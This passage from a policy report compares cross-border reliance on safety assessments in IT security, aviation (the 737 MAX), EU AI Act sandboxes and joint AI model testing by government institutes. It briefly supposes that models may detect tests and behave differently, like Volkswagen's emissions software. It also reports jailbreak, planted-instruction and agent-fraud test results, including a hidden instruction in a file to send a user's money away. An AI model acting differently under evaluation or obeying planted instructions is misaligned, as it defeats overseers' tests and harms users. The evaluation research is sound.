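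The scheme covers more of what happens after certification. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, products remain subject to monitoring and to procedures for handling and disclosing vulnerabilities while their certificates are valid. This should help in cases like Estonia's, provided the vendor reports what it knows.

It also opens certification to private companies. In *One Year of EUCC*, atsec, which has long been a testing laboratory, announces that it now also runs a certification body and has begun its first EUCC projects as national schemes come to an end. Because certificates are valid across the EU and certifiers compete for customers, the scheme could create the same incentives as crypto licensing under MiCA. Peer assessment and supervision by national authorities are meant to counter this, but it is too early to know whether they will.

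The EUCC coexists with the worldwide arrangement for now. Patel is unsure whether the American and European methods will converge, continue side by side with less mutual recognition, or split into regional regimes.

### How one authority validates another's aircraft

Aviation authorities approve an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer applies first to the authority of the country where it designs the aircraft, so Boeing goes to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Airbus to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Unlike a software vendor certifying a firewall, Boeing can't take a new jet to a more lenient country for its first approval. This rule prevents most forum shopping, but it leaves the first decision with a government that may care a great deal about its national manufacturer.

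Other authorities then validate the certificate under bilateral agreements. Under the agreement between the United States and the EU, in force since 2011, each side accepts the other's approval of many parts and small design changes without a technical review. For a new airliner, the second authority studies selected subjects, such as new technology and differences between the two sets of rules. It accepts the first authority's findings on the rest and issues its own certificate. Medical regulators would call this process for new airliners reliance, and the process for minor changes something close to recognition.

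Each side can still act at once if it thinks an aircraft is dangerous, whereas a host state under MiCA must let the home regulator respond first.

### The approval of the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an updated version of a jet that had been flying since the 1960s. Its larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The software responded to a single sensor, so a faulty reading could activate it repeatedly when the plane was flying normally.

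American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees, who act on the FAA's behalf. The FAA delegated most of the certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change or its significance.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated the certificate the same month. After the crashes, the FAA invited nine foreign aviation authorities and NASA to examine what had gone wrong. Their Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in October 2019 that the documents Boeing submitted had not evaluated the MCAS flight-control software as a complete and integrated function. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

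Foreign authorities chose what to study partly from information that came through the FAA, and they had little reason from those papers to single out MCAS. Several authorities approved the MAX without independently assessing MCAS, so their approvals added little to the FAA's.

Boeing also withheld information. In a 2021 agreement with American prosecutors, it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training airline pilots need. As a result, manuals and training materials did not mention MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots. An authority that relies on another authority's assessment also relies on what the manufacturer chose to tell that other authority.

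### Two crashes and the order of the groundings

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued an emergency directive about how pilots should respond to a faulty sensor and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. A congressional committee made this estimate public a year later.

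An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The next day, China's regulator became the first national authority to ground the model. On 12 March the FAA still said that it had no basis for a grounding and that no foreign authority had given it data that would justify one.

| Authority | Grounded the 737 MAX | Cleared it to return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
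| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

The FAA, which had certified the 737 MAX, was among the last regulators to ground it and the first to clear it. It may have been waiting for better evidence, as it cited new satellite data and findings from the crash site when it grounded the aircraft. But grounding it also meant admitting that the FAA's own approval was at fault, and foreign regulators had less to lose. Because they had the right to refuse an aircraft without American consent, they stopped most of the world's MAX flights before the FAA acted.

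That right can also serve other purposes. China kept the aircraft out for a year longer than the United States did, at a time of poor trade relations, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay was due to caution and how much to politics.

### EASA's own review

EASA departed from its usual validation process for the repaired aircraft. In April 2019 it set four conditions for a return to service. EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes itself, without delegating any of the work to the FAA, and carry out a wider independent review of the design. Investigators had to understand both accidents well enough, and pilots had to receive adequate training.

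EASA's engineers reviewed the rest of the flight controls as well as MCAS, and examined how crews would cope with several warnings at once. EASA's pilots flew the modified aircraft from Vancouver in September 2020, and the agency cleared it in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA. EASA let pilots silence a false stall alarm by pulling a circuit breaker, which the FAA had not allowed, and temporarily banned one type of high-precision approach.

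EASA then said it would examine American designs more closely and do more of its own safety assessments. In the United States, a 2020 law required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and limited what the FAA may delegate before checking a company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

Closer validation is slower and more expensive. In January 2021 Boeing delayed its next large jet, the 777X, and took a $6.5 billion charge on the programme. It cited stricter certification requirements around the world and weak demand during the pandemic among its reasons. Only a few authorities could carry out a review like EASA's, so smaller countries still depend on one of them, though they gain from having at least two to compare.

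### Using these safeguards for AI tests

A common method makes foreign results easier to compare, but following it does not guarantee a complete account of the system. Boeing's documents for the 737 MAX met the FAA's procedures but did not present MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, as a whole. Institutes that rely on each other's AI tests would need some evaluators who choose their own questions, particularly about new capabilities or safeguards.

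Peer audits work best if a bad result has consequences, but withdrawing all recognition is so drastic that states may never do it. Aviation has a milder measure. When the FAA downgraded Mexico's safety oversight rating in 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its earlier rating in 2023. Partners of a weak AI institute could similarly stop accepting its new results, either in all fields or in just one, such as biology, until it passed another audit.

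Incident reporting gives a host state a reason to re-examine a foreign approval. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, so Indonesia and Ethiopia led the two MAX inquiries. The manufacturer's home state takes part but doesn't control the findings. An AI scheme could give a country where a model has caused serious harm the same right to investigate, and require the developer and the home institute to supply test records.

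An obvious objection is that aircraft and firewalls change slowly, while developers change AI models every few months and adjust their safeguards in between. Experience with IT security supports this objection, because a Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. Patel explains that when the vendor releases a security update, customers can either install it and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version with a known weakness. The European Union has since distinguished major from minor changes to a certified product, so that minor ones don't require a full new evaluation.

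That distinction is harder to apply to AI, because a short period of extra training can remove a model's safeguards. Patel also notes that evaluators can list and test each encryption method a firewall supports, but nobody can list everything a machine-learning component may do. One option is to certify the process that produces each version and test samples of the output. Another is to certify a stable core and let the rest change. Patel thinks either would give up part of what a certificate now means.

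The 737 MAX suggests that assessments can fall behind product changes even when products develop slowly. Boeing changed MCAS during a certification that took about five years, and the assessment did not keep up. A duty to report changes that could invalidate an earlier test would therefore help in both aviation and AI, although an AI institute would have far less time to respond.

AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Regulators faced a similar problem with Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. European authorities had approved the cars for sale across the EU. The deception emerged after researchers in the United States measured exhaust fumes on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote that software, so investigators could look for it in the code, but a model may learn similar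 behaviour in training without its developer's knowledge. If several institutes all ran the same recognisable test, their agreement would be poor evidence that such a model is safe.

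## AI sandboxes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 combines product certification with the regulatory sandbox, which financial regulators invented. Every member state must give companies access to a sandbox where they can test AI systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. National authorities run these sandboxes, so a company may be able to pick the one it expects to be easiest. Developers of frontier models largely lack this choice, because the European Commission supervises those models centrally.

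### From application to exit report

The sandboxes mainly serve companies that plan to sell "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or rates borrowers. Before selling such a system, a company must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, companies can do the assessment themselves. Some biometric systems and regulated products need a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated.

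Article 57 requires each member state to set up at least one sandbox, alone or with other states, or to join an existing one that gives its companies equivalent coverage. Article 58 opens the sandboxes to any provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) that meets the selection criteria. Authorities must answer applicants within three months. Access is normally free for small companies, and small companies and start-ups based in the EU get priority. Participation is voluntary, and the 2024 text does not limit companies to their own country's sandbox.

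After agreeing on a plan with the authority, the company develops and tests its system under supervision for a limited time, in a simulation or with a small group of real users. The authority advises it on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the authority finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce, it can suspend the test temporarily or permanently. The authority must then inform the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees advanced AI. This duty covers suspensions, so it would not apply if the authority rejected an application or the company withdrew.

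At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, the results and the lessons. On request, it also gives the company written proof of the activities it completed successfully. Neither document is a certificate, but notified bodies and the authorities that police products already on sale must take the two documents "positively into account" and speed up their own assessments "to a reasonable extent". A German notified body must therefore give weight to a Spanish exit report but still reach its own conclusion, which makes this reliance rather than recognition.

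A company in a sandbox cannot be fined under the AI Act if it follows its sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to another law, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the test and gave guidance on compliance. An authority can still find that the company broke the law, and the company remains liable to anyone it harms. Most laws apply in full during the test. The main exception lets some public-interest projects reuse personal data under strict conditions.

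Under Article 58, the Commission's detailed rules should also aim to ensure that sandbox participation is "mutually and uniformly recognised" and has the same legal effects throughout the EU. This is a weak form of passporting because it applies to the effects of participation, not to a licence.

Poor results may be shared less widely than good ones. Under the 2024 text, the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, can read an exit report only if the company agrees. The report can be published only if both the company and the authority agree. A company with a bad report could therefore apply to a second sandbox whose authority has not seen it, unless the common rules require applicants to disclose earlier attempts.

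### The position in December 2026

The sandboxes were due by 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days before that deadline, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, and states now have until 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also postpones the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If a state opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, the maker of a recruitment tool will have four months before the rules apply, and the authority may take three of those months to answer the application.

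Deirdre Ahern, a legal scholar at Trinity College Dublin, surveyed the member states' preparations for AI sandboxes in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*. In June 2025, only Spain had a sandbox running.

| Stage in June 2025 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Running | Spain |
| Setting one up | Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland |
| Intentions declared | Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg, Netherlands |
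| No detailed public plan | 16 states, including France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Malta |

Ahern's lists leave out Greece, and other states may have opened sandboxes since. Finland, for example, expected its rules to be in force by February 2026. A state that still had no sandbox in December 2026 was not in breach of the Act.

Spain's pilot received 44 applications and accepted 12, or 27%, a slightly lower share than the FCA's financial sandbox accepted. Testing began about two months after applications closed. The projects included a credit-scoring tool, facial recognition, software that checks job applications and a telephone system for monitoring patients. Spain's data protection and medicines agencies took part. The government planned to publish technical guides based on the tests so that companies outside the sandbox could benefit too.

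The Commission is to set detailed rules in an implementing act, which will cover how companies apply to, take part in and leave the sandboxes. Ahern found that states were designing their sandboxes without it in 2025. The Omnibus widened the Commission's power so that the act could also settle how the sandboxes are governed, so any version covering governance must date from July 2026 or later. It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted the act, which European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, does not list among its seven milestones.

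The Omnibus also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox. The Commission's original proposal would have started one in 2028, according to CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU-level sandbox would be open only to systems that the AI Office supervises, so a company could not use it to escape a strict national authority.

*Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that the member states had agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in all fields. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) saw the Commission's draft as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up and build a shared culture of innovation. However, the principles are only a recommendation, so a state that wants an unusually lenient AI sandbox can ignore them.

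### Sandbox arbitrage

Ahern predicts that companies will "play sandbox arbitrage" if national sandboxes differ. The AI Act states its requirements broadly and leaves much of the sandboxes' design to the member states. Governments also want to attract AI companies, and some hope to gain by opening their sandboxes early. A company with a recruitment tool could apply to an authority that accepts its test for bias and avoid one that would reject it.

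Some companies would look for a less strict authority, or one with a reputation for favouring technology. Others might want a quick answer, or a single point of contact, as Luxembourg plans. Like Malta's crypto licences, a sandbox might be popular because it is lenient, efficient or both. Ahern accepts that competition between authorities can be healthy.

No one has yet observed this kind of arbitrage between AI sandboxes. Only one sandbox was running in June 2025, so companies could not choose between them, and Ahern thought it too early to compare national designs. The prediction is based on experience in other areas, including EU data protection law, where national authorities have applied the same rules differently.

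The risk of arbitrage also depends on how much a company could gain. A sandbox exit report doesn't give a company access to any national market, whereas a crypto licence gives it access to 27. The sandbox's protection from fines may be worth more than the report. If that protection has the same effect in every member state, as Article 58 intends, a lenient authority's guidance could shield a company from fines in stricter countries for what it did during the test. Ahern sees uniform recognition as a remedy for fragmentation, and it would stop states from ignoring each other's careful work. But it also makes a lenient sandbox more valuable to companies, so it would reduce arbitrage only if the authorities apply similar standards.

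Ahern argues more broadly that the sandboxes face problems of capacity, coordination and attractiveness. An authority needs people who understand machine learning, product safety and fundamental rights, and financial sandboxes have proved expensive to staff. According to Ahern's lists, eight of the ten states with an AI sandbox planned or running had run a financial one, compared with about half of the other states. That experience may have helped them, but governments keen on digital technology would probably set up both kinds anyway.

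Coordination is difficult even within one country. A medical AI system may fall under separate regulators for medicines, personal data and consumer protection, and all of them keep their powers during the test. A sandbox authority's reading of the Act may also conflict with the harmonised standards, the technical specifications that companies can follow to show compliance. According to European Parliament Research, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by October 2026, so the first sandboxes have had to advise companies largely without them.

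Companies may also decide that a sandbox isn't worth the trouble. They would have to show trade secrets to officials who may be dealing with their competitors and who might also discover violations. In return, they get neither relaxed rules nor a certificate. A company that follows harmonised standards gains a legal presumption that its system complies, which no sandbox can offer. Ahern reports anecdotal evidence that large firms with good lawyers may skip the sandboxes. Spain's sandbox had almost four applicants for every place, which suggests demand, but a first pilot may attract unusually high interest.

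Companies' ability to choose a country matters less if few of them want to enter a sandbox, so making the sandboxes more attractive could increase arbitrage. Ahern discusses a proposal to give successful participants a presumption of conformity, which would save them from repeating work. It would also turn a lenient authority's exit report into something close to an approval for the whole EU. Luxembourg has already gone some way in this direction with a sandbox meant to give companies "an assurance of compliance", though notified bodies would still issue the certificates.

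### The case for joint sandboxes

Two or more member states can run a sandbox together. Small countries could then share specialists that none of them could afford alone, and a company would get one interpretation of the Act for all the participating states. Their authorities would see the same evidence. A company that failed in one participating state could not start over in another, because it would face the same team.

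Conditions for cross-border testing are better in the EU than they were for GFIN, whose regulators worked under different laws and entry rules. The EU's authorities all apply the AI Act, and common selection criteria in the implementing act would remove much of the remaining difference between them.

Common criteria alone would do less than a joint team. They can set which companies enter a sandbox and what an exit report must contain, but not how hard an official looks for problems. American bank examiners, for example, differed in strictness under the same rules. A joint team deals with this more directly because its members have to agree on a result for each company.

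The benefits of joint AI sandboxes are still only predicted. In 2025 Ahern saw no sign that any member states planned to run one, and found few encouraging examples in finance. Governments that want to advertise their own sandbox have a reason not to merge it with a neighbour's, particularly if they hope to be known as the friendliest country for AI companies.

### Do sandboxes work at all?

Hilary Allen, in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a 2025 article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Law*, doubts that sandboxes are good policy. Supporters expect them to help useful products reach the market and to help regulators learn to write better rules. Allen finds some evidence that ten years of financial sandboxes have benefited participating firms, but little or none that they have benefited the public.

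The studies of the FCA's sandbox tracked firms' funding, survival and patents, but did not measure benefits to customers or improvements in the FCA's rules. The FCA's own 2017 review listed four successes, and Allen points out that three of them mainly helped the firms. This criticism of the evidence is fair, but it does not show that the public gained nothing.

Law professor Doug Sarro's research on Canadian crypto firms, which Allen cites, provides more direct evidence of harm. The firms were supposed to comply with the ordinary rules when they left the sandbox, but could not. The regulators kept the special arrangements in place; otherwise, they would have had to close the firms. They also tended to act on a risk only when it resembled one familiar from traditional finance or had harmed enough customers to attract public attention.

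Sandboxes also require a lot of resources. In a 2019 report by a United Nations adviser and a Cambridge research centre, almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had seriously underestimated what they would need. The report also found that regulators could settle most of firms' questions without a live test. Allen therefore prefers innovation offices, which advise companies without relaxing any rules.

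Allen's doubts about what regulators learn apply to sandboxes under the AI Act. Companies volunteer for a sandbox, so officials see few of those that already comply and few that deny the law applies to them. Officials may also come to see a new technology as its makers do, especially if they can't check what the companies tell them. And an authority that wants "its" companies to succeed may be reluctant to share bad news about them with other countries. Allen gives plausible reasons for this reluctance but doesn't measure it. GFIN's members did share applications and check them for contradictions.

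Other parts of the critique apply less to the EU's sandboxes. Allen mainly objects to sandboxes that suspend legal protections, and the AI Act's sandboxes mostly don't. The Canadian problem is also less likely when a company has few exemptions to lose, though an authority that has spent months guiding a company may still find it hard to act against that company later.

Allen is also sceptical about generative AI, partly because models in 2024 invented facts and miscounted the letters in a word. Models have since improved so much that these errors are weak evidence about current systems. The argument about sandboxes doesn't depend on that scepticism, because even a very useful technology can be supervised badly.

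Allen and Ahern partly agree on joint sandboxes. Allen accepts that a sandbox in a small market may be of little use by itself, and notes that Arizona's financial sandbox had one current participant and 13 former ones after about five years. But Allen thinks cross-border sandboxes would probably need harmonised law, which is politically hard to achieve and would take away each country's chance to stand out. The EU already has harmonised law, but it has yet to show that its governments will stop competing for companies.

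### Why frontier models are mostly outside this contest

Under Article 88 of the AI Act, the Commission has exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, and exercises it through the AI Office. A developer therefore cannot get a different supervisor by moving its headquarters from Dublin to Valletta. It also does not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, so there is no approval for it to seek from a more lenient member state.

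In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council also gave the AI Office exclusive power to supervise most AI systems whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. For example, the AI Office would normally supervise both Google's chatbot and the Gemini model inside it. If an unrelated start-up builds a recruitment tool on Gemini, national authorities remain responsible for the tool, and the start-up can look for a sandbox with favourable terms.

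CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions even for systems from a single group: AI in regulated products, some high-risk uses, and systems for law enforcement, border control, courts and certain financial institutions. National regulators in these fields know how people use the systems, which is a good reason to leave the work with them, but doing so also leaves some room for differences between countries.

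When the AI Office has exclusive control over a system, a national authority can ask the Office to act but has to rely on it to do so. The Office has four months to say whether it will act, and must give reasons if it won't. By comparison, aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX within days.

The AI Office can inspect premises, impose fines and accept binding commitments from companies. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand access to frontier models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. With a single supervisor, companies cannot choose among 27 national ones, but no other authority in the EU is responsible for catching a danger that this small team misses. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI companies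 as the first test of the new powers.

The EU centralised the supervision of AI models before national authorities could start competing over them, whereas crypto supervision is still split between national regulators and ESMA. Developers can still choose between the EU and the rest of the world, for instance by releasing a model later in Europe.

### Assessors outside the EU

The AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An American manufacturer of medical AI might therefore want an American laboratory to assess its product for the European market. Article 39 allows this if the EU has an agreement with the laboratory's country and the laboratory either meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies, including independence and competence, or ensures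 an equivalent level of compliance. The Digital Omnibus left the article unchanged.

Article 39 lets a foreign organisation apply European rules, but it does not oblige the EU to accept a product as safe because it satisfies American rules. This prevents the simplest form of regulatory arbitrage, because the organisation's home government can't attract business by weakening its own AI law. The quality of the organisation's work still matters, and so does the EU's ability to check it from a distance.

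Companies can already choose among notified bodies in different member states, so forum shopping could occur even without laboratories outside the EU. Companies pay the assessor they choose, as vendors of IT security products do. An agreement under Article 39 would let them choose assessors outside the EU as well. Peer audits like those under the Common Criteria would help keep standards similar.

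Article 39 also does little for frontier models, because notified bodies assess high-risk systems and not general-purpose models. If a system under the AI Office's supervision needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for that assessment. The article therefore gives no legal force in the EU to a British or American institute's tests of a new frontier model. The AI Office could give the results weight, but it would still have to judge for itself whether the developer had met its obligations.

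## Joint model tests by government AI institutes

Before the EU's AI Office gave weight to a British or American test, it would need to know whether its own evaluators would have reached the same result. Government institutes have been studying this question since 2024 by jointly testing the same models. In their first attempt, three institutes gave one model scores that differed by more than nine points on the same reading test.

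### The network and its powers

Ten members set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "safety" from the name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

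Members compare methods, run joint exercises and write guidance. The network cannot approve or block a model, and no member has to accept another's results. The AI Office can fine developers, but that power comes from the AI Act, not from the network. Members also have national interests. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said it would keep advocating in the network for both US interests and rigorous measurement (CAISI (2026)).

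A good result in a joint exercise therefore doesn't get a developer into any market, so developers have little reason to shop around for one. The exercises are more useful as evidence of whether states could rely on each other's tests if they wanted to.

### One model, three results

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to check whether the model makes up answers. The network acknowledged at the time that both tests were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, and said it wanted to study the process. The scores are not evidence about today's models, but they show how much a result can depend on who runs the test.

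| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD 2.0 | Prompting on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, reasoning before the answer |

These figures come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The SQuAD scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

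On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams shared their code and the model's full answers, and traced the differences to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long the model's output could be. After they debugged the code together, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

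With a pass mark of 90%, Singapore would at first have failed the model because of its own software. If the institutes had exchanged only their scores, they would not have known why they disagreed.

On SQuAD 2.0, the British and American scores differed by 9.4 points. Both margins of error were under half a point, so chance doesn't explain the gap. No team had made a mistake, but the American team spent extra time improving its prompts, while the other two gave the model simple instructions.

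A common pass mark means little if each country chooses its own way of measuring. If the three countries had agreed on a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore on the same questions. The American result would have admitted it to all three countries if one pass were enough, but either of the other results would have kept it out if all three had to pass it. With a pass mark of 75, it would have failed only in Britain.

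The problem gets worse when a high score indicates danger. Suppose the test had measured hacking skill, and 80 was the score at which a model became too dangerous to release. The Americans, who worked hardest to bring out the model's ability, would have blocked its release, and the other two would have allowed it. A developer looking for an easy tester would then want the one that makes the least effort. That country's law could be as strict as any other's, and foreign governments might not notice the difference in effort unless they saw the prompts.

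### Safeguards in ten languages

The American institute also ran a test in 14 languages during the pilot, and Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The network's next exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the UK as the leaders of that exercise.

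*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts for tests in English and nine other languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts concerned violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy and intellectual property, or tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions (jailbreaking). Singapore ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another AI model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgments.

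The human reviewers accepted 85% of one model's responses and 74% of the other's. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, and jailbreaking was the weakest area. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 percentage points.

Japan also ran the tests itself and found a much larger gap for attacks that planted conflicting instructions in the prompt. These attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. If Japan had relied on a foreign test in English, it would have missed a weakness that matters mainly to its own users.

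The AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Overall rates like these can hide how often a judge misses harmful answers. In one part of Japan's analysis, human reviewers rejected 111 of 800 responses, and the AI judge accepted more than half of those (59). It never rejected a response that the human reviewers accepted. Across the exercise, the most common cause of disagreement was a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

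Human reviewers also disagreed with each other. A model gave similar answers in English and French when asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection. The English reviewer thought the answer was too vague to act on, while the French reviewer thought it was detailed enough to be harmful. In Korea, four reviewers sometimes differed sharply, and some changed their minds when they saw the same response again. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

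The right answer to a test prompt can depend on national law. One prompt tested whether the models would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was no offence there. A country that accepts a foreign judgement about "illegal" content also accepts the foreign law behind it. This is probably less of a problem for hacking and weapons tests, because countries agree more about what counts as harm.

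### Agents that commit fraud or leak secrets

Nine of the ten members, all but the United States, took part in a third exercise in July 2025. The exercise tested agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), came out the following January.

Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that exposed the agent to malicious content, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group could cause harm if the agent was careless, such as a request to post some tweets, one of which contained a password. The tools only simulated their effects, so no agent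 could do real damage.

The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These pass rates are far below those for chatbots in the previous exercise, but they don't measure danger alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use the tools. In English, about 30% of the attempts at harmless tasks failed for one of these reasons. Each result came from a single run.

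AI judges did worse at evaluating agents than conversations. One disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% of the tasks and the other on about 28%. In most languages, they were too lenient. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the AI judges classified the request as harmless.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* summarises the British-led tests on cyberattacks. The British, Australian and EU teams first ran two models with identical settings, then varied the settings. When they made the models' output more random, one model became less accurate while the other hardly changed. Identical settings can therefore favour one model over another. Faults in the test environment also affected 13% to 40% of the failed tasks. A more capable model would probably have found a way around these faults, but some of the low scores may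 reflect the institutes' software as well as the models' abilities.

The reports don't identify which model received which score. That is reasonable for research on methods, but a regulator outside the exercise can't tell which agent passed only 23% of its tasks, and so can't warn anyone about it.

Members also had very different roles. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of all three exercises and found that the lead institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. It found no evidence that Canada or Kenya ran a model in any of them. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring method. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenya's reviewers were among those best placed to notice the errors. However, they had little control over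 the method.

Adan and colleagues note that the records can't show whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles. Either way, an institute that has only translated prompts and reviewed answers may struggle to repeat a foreign test it doubts.

### What institutes must agree on before exchanging results

If Japan wanted to use a British result, the two institutes would need to agree on at least the following points, or record them precisely enough for Japan to repeat the test.

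| Condition | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Model version and host | Companies that host a model may run it in compressed form or limit how much text it can handle |
| Safeguards | With its safeguards off, a model attempts tasks that the public version refuses |
| Prompts | Clear instructions and examples can bring out abilities that a basic prompt misses |
| Tools and test environment | A broken tool can make a capable agent fail |
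| Token limits and reasoning effort | A model that runs out of text or thinking time may fail a task it could have solved |
| Scoring | One success in ten attempts may count as a pass or as 10% |
| Effort to bring out ability | A team with a month to improve its methods may find more than a team with a day |

A joint British and American test from July 2026 shows how much the scoring rule matters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a single set of findings from the two institutes on a Chinese model, which they tested shortly before its planned open-weight release. In one test, the model had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, using at most 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, but finished the whole attack in one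 of ten attempts.

A tester who reports the average would describe a model that gets about halfway, while one who reports the best attempt would describe a model that can take over a small, poorly defended network by itself. Chance could also lead two honest institutes with identical methods to disagree about whether the model can take over the network. If its true success rate is 10%, a second institute that made ten attempts of its own would see no success 35% of the time (0.9^10).

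The published assessment also includes test conditions that a foreign reader would need to know. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison does not describe the public versions. They ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, which made their estimate of its overall skill less certain.

### The 2026 guidance and its gaps

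The network completed its first best-practice document when members met in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says agreement between the institutes should make evaluations easier to compare. The guidance is mainly for outside organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, according to the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

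NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) says that evaluators who compare models should always score answers in the same way. It allows them to use different prompts for different models if they want to find the most each can do, since a prompt that suits one model may make another perform worse. This is sensible, but it means two institutes can both follow the guidance and get different scores.

To avoid prompts that fit the test questions too closely, the document suggests, as a rule of thumb, that evaluators improve their prompts on 70–80% of the questions and report results only for the remaining 20–30%, which they must not look at beforehand. They should also keep complete logs, record which settings they tried and discarded, and check AI judges against human reviewers on a sample of answers. With such records, a foreign institute could at least see how hard the testers had tried.

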